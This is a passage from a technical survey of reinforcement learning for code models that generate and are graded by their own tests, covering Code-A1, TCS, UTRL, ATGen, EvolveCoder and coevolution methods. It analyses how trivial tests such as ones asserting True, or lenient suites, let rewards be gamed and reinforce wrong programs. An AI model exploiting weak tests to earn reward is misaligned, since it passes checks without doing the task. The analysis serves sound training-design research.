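*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of what weak tests do to a single model. It runs all the sampled programs on all the sampled tests and uses the results to pick a group of programs that appear correct. It rewards the programs in that group, along with the tests that one randomly chosen program from the group passes. A test that just asserts True would always earn this reward, so Fan and colleagues add a mutation reward, based on each test's mutation score against the chosen program.

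They trained three models with and without the mutation reward. The table gives average scores on the code benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Without mutation reward | With mutation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7 | 35.3 | 42.2 |

Without the mutation reward, the tests were weak and the largest model lost nearly all of its improvement, but none of the models ended below its starting point. Results were worse when Fan and colleagues generated new tests throughout training but trained the model only to write programs. The 7-billion-parameter model then fell from 34.7 to 32.9.

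ZeroCoder has another weakness that better tests alone may not fix. Its rule for picking out correct programs assumes a certain level of accuracy in the programs and tests, but that accuracy changes during training. Fan and colleagues found that with fixed rules, the share of wrong programs among those selected could rise over time. In the experiments in the table, they retuned the rule at every step using a small outside check of ten problems with known solutions and tests.

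The most severe collapse occurred on a related task. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write short Python programs with inputs and to predict what those programs print. In some runs, the system checked that each program ran and gave the same output twice before adding the task to the training data. With this check, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward for a prediction depended only on agreement with the model's other predictions. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested.

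Even rewards based on the program's actual output did not prevent this, because the training data filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run. In a simple artificial language where every program has only one possible output, those rewards kept accuracy near its starting level without the check, but rewards for agreement still led to collapse. Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling which tasks enter training matters more than adjusting the reward. Their runs with the check also show that one model can learn from opposed rewards, since the task writer received a higher reward when the predictions were wrong. However, each task has a single right answer that can be compared directly with the prediction, so these experiments cannot show what happens when a test suite lets wrong programs pass.

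| System | Models | Test generator sees the program | What sets the program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTRL | Two | No | Generated tests, checked by a reference solution |
| Code-A1 | Two | Yes | Generated tests, checked by a reference solution |
| Code-A1's baseline | One | No | Generated tests, checked by a reference solution |
| CURE | One | No | The dataset's tests |
| TCS | One | Yes | The dataset's tests |
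| Sol-Ver | One | Partly | Its own tests, unchecked |
| Self-Questioning | One | No | Its own tests, unchecked |
| ZeroCoder | One | No | Agreement between its own programs and tests |

Sol-Ver comes closest to the setup that Wang and colleagues warn about. It uses the program to select test cases for branch coverage but predicts their expected outputs from the problem description. None of these systems uses reinforcement learning to train a single model that reads each program, writes its tests and is then rewarded for the program based on those tests. The evidence so far suggests that a single model needs some protection against trivial or ambiguous tests, which need not come from a second model.

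### Rewards from different tests are hard to compare

Letting the test generator read the program has a drawback that the Code-A1 paper does not discuss. GRPO treats a higher reward within a group as the sign of a better program. In Code-A1, however, each program faces its own tests, so its pass rate also depends on luck and on how easily the test generator can find its flaw. The consequences described here are an inference from the algorithm, and Wang and colleagues did not measure them.

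Suppose a group contains two copies each of two wrong programs. The first program gives the right answer on 95% of ordinary inputs but plainly lacks a step for repeated numbers. The test generator aims nearly every test at that omission, and the program passes 25% of them. The second program fails on half of all ordinary inputs, but its code is so tangled that the test generator writes general tests instead, and it passes 50%. GRPO gives the first program an advantage of −1 and the second, which is worse, +1. If both had run on the same ordinary inputs, the signs would be reversed. The effect can be large, as when the faulty threeSum program's pass rate fell from 100% to 25%.

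Correct programs pass every valid test, whichever program it was written for, so a wrong program can tie with them but never outscore them. The distortion therefore affects only the ranking of wrong programs, and it probably matters most on hard problems, where every program in the group may be wrong. It also depends on partial credit, because an all-or-nothing reward gives zero to every program that fails any test, however many of its tests target the same bug.

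Code-A1 reduces the problem in two ways. It averages each program's pass rate over eight suites, which reduces the effect of luck but not of a consistent difference in how easy the flaws are to find. When it has stored tests from earlier rounds, it also runs all programs for the same coding problem on those tests, and the results make up half the reward.

Pooling the new tests and running every program on all of them would be a more complete solution. TCS does this when it chooses between finished programs. In Code-A1, each problem would require 2,560 test runs per step instead of 320, because each of the eight programs would run on all 320 tests. The pool would still contain many tests for any bug that several programs share, but every program would run on the same tests.

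Black-box testing avoids this problem because the same tests can be run on every program. Wang and colleagues, who developed CURE, count this reuse as an advantage when choosing between many candidates. The Code-A1 team also hid the programs from their trained test generator when they used it to choose among 16 candidates, and they ran every candidate on every suite. However, their ablation suggests that during training, the benefit of targeted tests outweighs the loss of comparability.

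## Controlling difficulty as training proceeds

Tests that no longer distinguish good candidates from bad ones were a problem in evolutionary computing before language models existed. In evolutionary computing, a computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best with small random changes and repeats this for many generations. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, used this method to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Hillis wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. The best network known at the time, from 1969, took 60.

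Hillis scored each network by the share of randomly chosen lists it sorted correctly. After a few generations, nearly all the working networks sorted most of the lists, so the tests did little to show which network was better. The best network from these runs took 65 steps. Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each member of a second population was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of lists its opposing network failed to sort. These runs were faster and gave consistently better results, and the best network took 61 steps.

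Sorting avoids some difficulties of testing code. The correct output for any list is the same list in order, so a test cannot have a wrong expected output, and some possible network can always pass it. But the scoring did not discourage tests that every network failed.

### Disengagement and reduced virulence

Later researchers used the term "disengagement" for the loss of signal when one side wins every contest. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), trace the concept to earlier work by Watson and Pollack. When every test set beats every candidate, all the test sets have the maximum score and all the candidates have the minimum, so selection has no basis for preferring one test set or candidate over another. The same happens if the candidates win every time.

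When tests are so easy or so hard that every solution in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and the code model doesn't change unless a KL penalty moves it. This does less damage than the same problem in coevolution, where the population keeps mutating at random and good solutions degrade until the two sides happen to become evenly matched again.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to give the highest fitness to test sets that win often but not always. They call it reduced virulence, after natural parasites, which may do better if they do not kill their host. Let x be the share of contests that a test set wins, divided by the share won by the most successful test set in that generation. Its fitness is

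f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ is between 0.5 and 1. The fitness peaks at x = λ, where it equals 1. With λ at 0.75, a test set that wins everything gets 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625, or 0.89, the same as one that wins half its contests. The table assumes that the most successful test set wins every contest.

| Share of contests won | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
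| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

When λ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 4x(1 − x). If the most successful test set wins every time, this is four times the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and GRPO works only when that variance is above zero.

Cartlidge and Bullock tried the formula on a toy problem in which two populations of 100-bit strings compete to contain more ones. They gave one side an advantage by making three quarters of its mutations produce a one, compared with half for the other. With λ at 1, the favoured side pulled ahead, selection stopped, and both populations drifted back towards the share of ones that mutation alone would produce. In one run this lasted from generation 250 to 500, but it did not happen when they repeated the run with the same random seed and lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250. With λ at 0.75 from the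 start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both contained more ones than either would have reached alone.

These are typical single runs on a very simple problem. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), an earlier paper by the same researchers, applied reduced virulence to sorting networks, and the results suggest that it can also help on practical problems.

Populations with a low λ tended to settle at a mediocre level where both sides kept winning some contests and neither improved. The method also works only as prevention, because if every test set already wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all get the same fitness whatever the value of λ.

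More varied tests do not necessarily prevent disengagement. Resource sharing, a common way to keep a population varied, splits the credit for beating an opponent among all who beat it. Cartlidge and Bullock cite work by Juillé and Pollack, who used resource sharing but still had to limit the difficulty of their test problems to prevent disengagement.

### Rewards that peak at intermediate solve rates

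Two systems from 2025 apply a similar idea to language models. In Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, one model invents short programming puzzles and also solves them. In R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. If p is the solve rate, Absolute Zero rewards the writer of a task with

1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

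and the main part of R-Zero's reward is

1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

R-Zero has no answer key, so it computes p as the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. Its reward is highest when p is one half, whereas Absolute Zero's is highest for tasks the model solves only rarely.

Both formulas control task difficulty. If they were used to reward a test generator instead, p would be the share of programs that pass its suite. The table shows the resulting rewards for eight programs, along with the reward for pure opposition, which is the share of programs that fail.

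| Programs that pass | Pure opposition | Absolute Zero's formula | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either formula would remove the reward for suites that every program passes or every program fails. But a test suite also has to give the right verdict on each program, and the formulas can reward suites that don't. Suppose one of the eight programs is correct, three are near-misses and four are broken. A strict suite passes only the correct program and earns 0.25 under R-Zero's formula. A suite without edge cases also passes the three near-misses and earns 1.00, so the test generator would get four times as much reward for the suite that reinforces wrong programs.

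Absolute Zero's formula would still give the strict suite a higher reward in this case, 0.88 against 0.50. The formula fails when none of the programs is correct, because a strict suite then gets no reward, while a suite that passes exactly one wrong program gets 0.88, the highest reward possible with eight programs. The next training step reinforces that program, which may be the best of the eight or may just have the bug that the suite missed.

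Solve-rate rewards are therefore better for choosing problems than for judging tests. A system could favour problems that the code model sometimes solves and let the test generator look for every bug in the resulting programs. ACE comes closest to using a solve-rate reward for tests, since it favours inputs on which some programs finish and others fail.

### Regret instead of pure opposition

An alternative is to reward tests that one solver passes and another fails. This idea comes from PAIRED, a 2020 method by Dennis and colleagues for training agents in simulated environments such as mazes. If the designer of a maze earns its reward whenever the agent fails, it can simply wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing. PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the designer for the regret:

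regret = antagonist's score − agent's score

If a maze has no way through, both agents and the designer score zero. A maze that both agents solve equally well also gives no regret. The designer gets a reward only when the antagonist solves the maze and the other agent does worse.

In code training, the effect of using regret depends on what replaces the antagonist. If a reference solution does, the regret for a valid test is the share of the code model's programs that fail it, because the reference solution passes every valid test. This is essentially the difficulty reward that UTRL and ATGen already use, so it does not discourage valid tests that every program fails.

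The best of the code model's own programs could also serve as the antagonist. With all-or-nothing results, the best program scores 1 if any program passes and 0 if none does, while the average score is p. The regret is 1 − p if at least one program passes and 0 otherwise, which is Absolute Zero's formula. It has the same weakness, since a program that passes alone may be wrong. A compromise would be to use a separate code model somewhat stronger than the one in training. The test generator would earn nothing for bugs that even the stronger model cannot avoid. Neither UTRL nor Code-A1 uses a second code model in this way.

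### Teaching correct tests before difficult ones

A test generator can also lose its learning signal when its task is too hard. TCS deals with this by training in two stages. In stage 1, a test gets a reward of 1 if its expected output matches the reference solution's and it is not a copy of an example in the problem statement, and 0 otherwise. In stage 2, the test must meet the same conditions and also make a particular wrong program fail. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure, and the test does not have to make any other program fail.

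The wrong programs come from a buffer of programs the model recently wrote. During stage 1, the buffer takes any program that runs without a syntax error or timeout. Stage 1 rewards do not depend on the program, but the prompt includes one so that its format stays the same in both stages. When stage 2 begins, TCS empties the buffer and admits only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests. It drops programs after a set number of training steps, so that the test generator trains on mistakes the model still makes.

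Xu and colleagues switch stages when about 75% of the generated tests in a training batch are correct, around when progress in stage 1 begins to slow. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached this threshold at step 200 of 450, and the 7-billion-parameter model at step 40 of 200.

A calculation shows why the smaller model earned almost no reward for many steps when it started with the stage 2 reward. Suppose 10% of a model's tests are correct and a tenth of those break the program. Only 1% of tests then earn the stage 2 reward, and 85% of groups of 16, the size that TCS uses, contain no test that earns it. If stage 1 raises correctness to 75% and a tenth of the correct tests still break the program, 7.5% of tests earn the reward and the share of groups with none falls to 29%, even though the model hasn't learned anything about finding bugs.

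To see what stage 2 adds, Xu and colleagues compared the full method with stage 1 alone on the 7-billion-parameter model, using the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of TACO problems solved. In the last two columns, the system chose one of 16 programs using either a public test alone or the public test plus the model's own tests.

| Training | Single program | Chosen with public test | Chosen with both |
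|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 24.23 | 35.83 | 36.70 |
| Both stages | 24.09 | 36.26 | 39.40 |

After stage 1 alone, the model's own tests added 0.87 points to what the public test achieved, compared with 3.14 points after both stages. Correct but easy tests therefore contributed little. Stage 2 did not make the model better at writing programs, which is unsurprising because TCS rewards programs only on the dataset's tests.

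The evidence for the buffer is less direct. Xu and colleagues also trained models to imitate a fixed collection of correct tests, each of which broke a particular program. After this training, using the 7-billion-parameter model's own tests to choose among 16 programs raised its score by 8.4 points, compared with 11.3 after TCS. They attribute the difference to training on the model's current mistakes. But TCS also uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so the comparison does not isolate the buffer's contribution.

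TCS thus uses stage 1 to keep the test generator's task from being too hard, and stage 2 to keep its tests from being too easy. The switch between stages is abrupt, and Xu and colleagues suggest that gradually shifting the balance between the two rewards might work better. They did not try this because of the computation it would require.

### Alternating rounds

UTRL controls difficulty by training one model at a time. Lee and colleagues first trained the test generator against programs from the untrained code model. The share of programs the generator caught levelled off after about 50 steps at 0.626, a gain of only about 0.02. They then trained the code model against this generator. By the time they resumed training the generator, its catch rate had fallen to 0.375, and more training raised it to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement.

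The code model wrote more correct programs after the update, but this explains only part of the drop. If about 15% of its programs were correct at that point, the same share as after training, the tests caught about 44% of the wrong ones, down from at least 63% before the update. The code model's remaining mistakes were therefore harder for this test generator to find.

The test generator still had bugs left to find in the first round. The untrained code model solves fewer than 12% of the problems, so at least a quarter of its programs were wrong but went undetected. Yet the test generator improved more than three times as much in the second round, against programs that were harder to break. This may be because the harder programs separated good test suites from mediocre ones more clearly, but Lee and colleagues did not measure this.

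Alternating rounds mainly address tests that have become too easy, since each new round begins with programs from a code model that has adapted to the old tests. They also loosely limit difficulty, because the test generator cannot improve while the code model is catching up. But the schedule includes no check for problems that the code model can no longer solve. Lee and colleagues expect a larger test generator to keep improving for more rounds, but they tested repeated rounds only with a 4-billion-parameter model.

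### Harder bugs only when needed

ATGen trains only a test generator, so the task becomes too easy once the generator can break every program in the training data. Training starts with a set of buggy programs. After the generator writes a test for one of them, ATGen uses GPT-4o-mini to write new programs for the same problem. If one of these passes the new test but fails the human-written tests, it replaces the old program in the training data.

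Li and colleagues sample ordinary attempts from GPT-4o-mini, which sees only the problem description, and keep those that happen to be wrong in a suitable way. Asking it directly for a program with a well-hidden bug would have been cheaper, but they worried that the test generator would then learn to find artificial bugs.

In unconditional mode, ATGen looks for a replacement for the current program every time. In adaptive mode, it does so only if the test generator has already broken that program. The table gives the percentage of 911 buggy programs for which the trained model wrote a correct test that broke the program. The hard third contains the programs that were hardest for an untrained 7-billion-parameter model to break.

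| Training | 3B model, all | 3B model, hard third | 7B model, all | 7B model, hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without new programs | 29.96 | 19.07 | 34.02 | 18.42 |
| Unconditional | 32.38 | 21.38 | 34.57 | 19.73 |
| Adaptive | 30.95 | 19.40 | 36.99 | 21.05 |

New programs helped slightly in every column. The largest gain for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 34.02% to 36.99%, amounts to 27 more programs. Adaptive mode was better for the larger model and unconditional mode for the smaller one. Li and colleagues suggest that a stronger model benefits from focused challenges and a weaker one from constant variety. The reversal could also be due to chance, since there is only one result for each setting.

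They also varied how many attempts ATGen makes to find a replacement program.

| Maximum attempts | Share of harder programs | Correct expected output | Input breaks the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1% | 74.09% | 47.96% |
| 20 | 23.0% | 72.99% | 49.50% |
| 30 | 23.7% | 70.69% | 49.94% |

With 30 attempts instead of 10, the share of inputs that would break the program rose by two points, but the share of correct outputs fell by more than three. Harder targets seem to lead the model to write inputs whose correct outputs it cannot work out. The last ten attempts also found few additional programs. ATGen is meant to remove the limit that a fixed set of bugs places on difficulty, but GPT-4o-mini is not trained, so the bugs can only be as subtle as the mistakes it makes.

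ATGen's loop counters easy tests by giving the test generator programs that its latest test missed. Adaptive mode also avoids replacing a program that is already difficult. Neither mode takes into account whether a code model could learn from the tests, because no code model trains in the loop.

### Choosing which samples to train on

Some methods leave the tests unchanged and select which problems go into each update. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO by Yu and colleagues, drops every problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It keeps sampling problems until the batch is full, so every group of attempts in the update has a nonzero advantage.

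The more groups the filter drops, the more the system has to sample. For groups of eight attempts at a solve rate of 10%, about 43% are uniform, meaning every attempt has the same result, so the system has to sample about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. At a solve rate of 2%, it has to sample 6.7. In adversarial training, a stronger test generator lowers the solve rate and so increases the sampling the filter requires.

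DAPO's filter drops groups in which every program passes or every program fails, whether the tests were too easy or too hard, but it does not correct the tests. It keeps groups in which programs with small errors pass and broken programs fail, so training still reinforces the programs with small errors.

If every program in a group passes, an adversarial system could write harder tests for the same programs, and if every program fails, it could move on to another problem. Writing new tests might take less compute than sampling more programs. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, writing one test took 22% to 34% as many tokens as writing one program. None of the adversarial systems described here writes new tests in response to a group's results during training.

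Code-A1 uses a rule called TopVar to select training samples for its test generator. Test suites written against the same program form a group. For each problem, Code-A1 calculates the standard deviation of the rewards within each group and trains the test generator only on the group with the highest value. It still uses all the suites to grade the code model's programs. Wang and colleagues introduced the rule partly to balance computing time, since the test generator would otherwise train on 64 answers per problem while the code model trains on eight.

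When every test suite breaks a program completely, the rewards are identical and TopVar skips that program. It favours programs that some suites break and others do not, and the test generator can learn most about finding bugs from these. Choosing programs whose rewards vary most also avoids groups in which GRPO would turn tiny differences in reward into full-size updates.

However, rewards can vary because suites differ in how many answers they get right, rather than in whether they catch bugs. Suppose that, for a correct program, half the suites get all five answers right and the other half get two right. With no stored tests, Code-A1 gives these suites rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Now suppose that, for a near-miss program, every suite is valid and half of them catch the bug on two of five cases. Those suites earn 0.7 and the rest earn 0.5, so the standard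 deviation is only 0.10. TopVar would choose the correct program, which has no bug to find, and the test generator would practise predicting answers.

TopVar helps preserve the test generator's learning signal. It does not directly help the code model, which trains on all eight of its programs even if they all have the same reward. Wang and colleagues do not report a run without TopVar, so its effect on the results is unknown.

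### Hardening the tests before training

EvolveCoder adjusts difficulty before reinforcement learning starts and then leaves the tests fixed. Ruan and colleagues collected problems from five public datasets, removed near-duplicates, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each problem in a harder form with about 20 test cases. For each problem, they sampled 64 programs from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and ran every program on every test. The results guide the rest of the procedure, which writes new tests in two ways.

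To find bugs that the existing tests miss, the system first removes tests that nearly every program passes. It then selects the two programs with the highest pass rates and three whose patterns of passes and failures differ most. It gives a language model the problem, the remaining tests, these five programs and their results, and the model writes tests for cases not yet covered.

The system selects five programs with the same or nearly the same pattern of results. To separate them, the language model has to write tests that at least one of the five passes and at least one fails. This rule excludes tests that are trivial or impossible for those five programs.

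A final filter removes tests that fewer than 10% of the 64 programs pass, along with most tests that duplicate another test's results. It also drops problems that have fewer than five tests left or that more than 60 programs solve perfectly. Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds. Tests written to separate similar programs survived the filter more often than tests written to find new bugs. This favours the rule that each test must split the programs, although the filter itself removes tests that do not.

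They then trained Qwen3-4B separately on each round's data, using the same settings. The last column is the average of five scores from four sets of coding benchmarks.

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Before hardening | 18,803 | 10.8 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 57.2 | 47.2 |
| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 48.5 |
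| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 59.7 | 49.0 |

The average rose with every round, so harder tests did not stop this model from learning. The three rounds of hardening added 2.4 points, more than the 1.8 points from training on the original tests. But harder tests may not account for all of this gain, because the final dataset also has more than three times as many tests per problem and 15% more problems, as additional ones met the filter's requirements. A comparison with the same problems and an equal number of ordinary new tests would show how much the targeting matters.

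EvolveCoder addresses both failures by removing tests that nearly all or hardly any programs pass. But it applies these limits to the 64 sampled programs, not to the model in training. A test that only the 32-billion-parameter models pass would survive the filter, yet every program that a 4-billion-parameter model writes might fail it. As the model improves, other tests will become too easy for it, and EvolveCoder has no way to replace them during training.

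## Keeping failed tests and using them again

Code-A1 writes new tests at every step, so a test that exposed a bug at one step may be missing from the next. A program with the same bug could then earn full reward. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues save failed tests in a store called the Mistake Book and reuse them when the same coding problem comes up again.

### How a test enters and leaves the store

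The store starts empty and keeps a separate list of tests for each problem, with a count for each test. When a problem comes up, the system retrieves the stored tests with the highest counts. It runs all eight new programs on them, and runs each program on the new tests written for it. After these runs, the system adds any test that a program failed to the list with a count of 1, or raises the count by 1 if the test is already there. When a program passes a stored test, the system lowers that test's count by 1, and deletes the test if the count reaches zero.

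Training lasts 111 steps and uses 256 of the 9,688 problems in each step, so each problem comes up about three times. A printed sample of the store includes a test with a count of 12, so a single visit to a problem must be able to change the count several times.

Suppose the test generator writes the threeSum test [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] for three of the eight programs, and all three return duplicate triplets. If each program's result changes the count by 1, the test's history might look like this:

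| Visit to the problem | Programs run on the test | Fail | Pass | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Third | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 (deleted) |

This counter comes from the paper's appendix. The main text has no counts and removes a test once the programs pass it, but doesn't specify how many of the eight must pass it. Its formula adds the newly failed tests and then subtracts the newly passed ones. Taken literally, the formula would delete the threeSum test on the second visit, when five programs still fail it. The store would then keep only tests that no program passes, which are useless for telling programs apart. The counter avoids this because a test's count falls only when more programs pass it than fail it.

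### How stored tests change a program's reward

If a problem has no stored tests, a program's reward is its average pass rate on the new suites. Otherwise the reward is

R = (pass rate on stored tests + average pass rate on new tests) / 2

Suppose the new tests are easy. Program A passes all of them but only 20% of the stored tests, while program B passes 90% of the new tests and 80% of the stored ones. Without the stored tests, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.90, so training favours A. With them, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.85, so training favours B.

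The stored tests make up half the reward, however few there are. If only one test is stored for a problem, it counts as much as all 40 new test cases together, and a program that fails only that test earns 0.50.

### Three purposes of the store

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the tests, one of which is to make the rewards steadier, since the difficulty of new tests varies by chance. The stored tests also give all eight programs some tests in common. The test generator benefits less, because the pass rate on stored tests cancels out of its reward under GRPO.

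The store is also meant to show whether the test generator is improving, by comparing how often programs pass the new tests and the stored ones. This comparison makes the new tests look too easy, because the store contains only tests that some program has failed, while the new suites also include easy ones. Suppose programs fail 30% of the new tests on both the first and second visits, and pass 40% of the stored tests on the second. The new tests then look much easier than the stored ones, with a pass rate of 70% against 40%, although the generator is writing tests exactly as hard as before.

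The third purpose is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while learning something new. A stored test can detect this only while it remains in the store, which deletes tests once programs pass them often enough. If the model in the table started returning duplicate triplets again on a fourth visit, the relevant test would already be gone. The counter gives more protection than the rule in the main text because it delays deletion, but neither rule keeps tests for skills the model seems to have mastered.

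### Results with and without the store

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Code-A1 with and without the Mistake Book.

| Measure | With the store | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 72.69 | 69.66 |
| MBPP+ | 63.33 | 63.94 |
| BigCodeBench | 34.82 | 33.73 |
| Average of the three code benchmarks | 56.95 | 55.78 |
| Test accuracy (pass@5) | 27.05 | 25.50 |
| Mutation score (mut@5) | 26.41 | 27.41 |
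| Combined test score | 7.14 | 6.99 |

Without the store of failed tests, the code average falls below 56.23, the average for the model trained on human-written tests, so Code-A1's advantage over fixed tests at this model size depends on the store. Most of the drop comes from HumanEval+, where three points are about five problems. There is also only one result for each setting.

Removing the store hardly changes the test generator, though its tests become slightly less accurate and slightly better at finding bugs. This may be because difficulty has less weight in the generator's reward when a problem has stored tests, so removing the store pushes the generator towards harder tests. The experiment therefore changes both models' rewards, and the effect on the code model may not come entirely from losing the old tests.

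Wang and colleagues attribute the lower code scores to forgetting, but a benchmark score cannot show whether the model forgot something or never learned it. Running the final model on the deleted tests would be a more direct check.

The training curves show the store taking effect at step 38, when problems start to repeat and programs first face stored tests. The overall pass rate at first falls below that of the run without the store, as one would expect when half the reward comes from tests that earlier programs failed. Wang and colleagues report that the model eventually performs better than the one trained on human-written tests.

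The number of deleted tests also jumps after step 38. Wang and colleagues describe this as a surge in bug fixes, but the timing is partly automatic, since programs cannot pass a stored test until its problem comes up again. Later, the numbers of tests added and deleted per step converge. The researchers interpret this as a balance between a test generator that finds subtler bugs and a code model that repairs them. Similar numbers would also appear if the test generator kept finding the same few kinds of bug and the code model kept fixing them.

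### Stored tests that no program passes

Stored tests that are too hard lower the reward of every program that still fails them, but in Code-A1 this does not by itself remove the learning signal. Suppose four programs pass 80% of the new tests, the other four pass 40%, and all eight fail every stored test. Their rewards drop from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.2, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. With an all-or-nothing reward, a single stored test that every program fails would reduce all eight rewards to zero.

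Stored tests can provide a signal when all eight programs pass a set of trivial new tests. The advantages are then zero unless some programs fail a stored test that others pass. Stored tests can remove a signal only when the differences between programs in the two halves of the reward cancel out. For example, a program that passes every new test and no stored ones earns 0.50, and so does a program that passes every stored test and no new ones.

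Tests that every program fails take up half the reward without helping to rank the programs. The ranking then depends entirely on the new tests, which differ from program to program. The deletion rule removes tests that have become easy, but it never removes a test that no program passes. Its count rises by eight on every visit, and because the system retrieves tests with the highest counts first, the least informative tests get priority.

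The kept tests include any with a wrong expected output. Two tests in the printed sample, with counts of 10 and 12, expect a function called can_rearrange_to_palindrome to return False for "aaa" and "aa", but both strings are palindromes. The second argument, which is 1 in both tests, may change what the function has to check. If the reference solution is wrong, though, every correct program will fail these tests. Each problem is visited only three times, so such tests have little time to accumulate. A longer run would need an age limit or a rule for discarding tests that no program passes.

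### Archives of past opponents

Researchers in evolutionary computing saw a similar form of forgetting in the 1990s. In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved simulated predator robots that tried to touch prey robots, and prey that tried to escape. Each robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations. Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still, so the prey evolved to keep moving. Predators then evolved to lie in wait, which made staying still the better strategy for the prey again. In the best run, the prey evolved constant movement at generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again at generations 58 and 98. Averaged over ten runs, neither side improved against the full range of opponents.

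In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a remedy called the hall of fame, which keeps the best opponent from each generation and continues to test new candidates against those opponents (Casas, 2015, *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*). When Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations, performance rose steadily to near the maximum and strategies became more stable.

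The hall of fame keeps opponents after later generations have learned to beat them, so it can detect a lost skill that the Mistake Book would miss. However, Nolfi and Floreano warn that current opponents count for less as the archive of old ones grows. Code-A1 avoids this because new tests always make up half the reward.

Archives can also fill up with near-copies. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) describes later designs that keep only distinct opponents that no other opponent outperforms. Code-A1 could use a similar rule, since several of its threeSum tests, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and [−4, 2, 2, 2, 2], expose the same bug. If the store held only those tests, a program with that bug would lose half its reward even if it handled everything else correctly.

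Candidates that do well against an archive of past opponents may still do poorly against new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, warn that candidates can overfit to the archived opponents. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four methods on predator and prey robots and found that all four eventually improved performance against unfamiliar opponents. The best method, which used no archive, tested candidates against some of the current opponents and used the rest to check whether each improvement carried over.

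### Replaying successful answers

Training a model again on stored results is called experience replay. Most recent versions for language models store the model's successful answers, whereas Code-A1 stores the tests its programs failed. Wang and colleagues cite one such method, *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is applied mainly to mathematics. When ExGRPO returns to a problem, it combines one stored correct answer with seven new attempts, so the group has one success to learn from even if all seven are wrong. A stored test cannot provide such a success, because it changes only how the system grades the programs.

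ExGRPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six maths benchmarks from 45.3 to 48.3. It also kept Llama-3.1 8B learning on data where ordinary training collapsed, because the model could reuse its few early successes. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists a more selective method, ARPO, which replays a success only when every new attempt has failed.

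Stored successes can still be misleading. Zhan and colleagues found that some correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and that repeatedly replaying them spread the fault. In adversarial training, an old program can also stop counting as a success when the tests improve. For example, the faulty threeSum program would have qualified for storage until the test generator found its bug. The system would have to rerun each stored program on the latest tests before using it again.

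Stored answers also go out of date as the model changes. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards old answers and favours those with large advantages. TCS also limits the age of its stored programs. An age limit matters less for Code-A1, because the correct output for an input stays the same and because it uses stored tests only to grade programs, not to train the test generator.

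ExGRPO and Code-A1 also differ in which stored items they prioritise. ExGRPO retires problems that the model solves on every attempt and prioritises those it solves about half the time. When Zhan and colleagues shifted the priority towards problems with a solve rate of 25%, the average score fell from 48.4 to 46.3. Making the range of prioritised solve rates broader or narrower around 50% lowered the score by about as much, so the harder problems may not have been the cause.

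Code-A1 could similarly favour stored tests that some programs pass and others fail, but it would need to count passes and failures separately. Its counter cannot identify these tests, because a count of 2 could mean two failures and no passes, or ten failures and eight passes.

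## Whether adversarial tests train better code models than fixed tests

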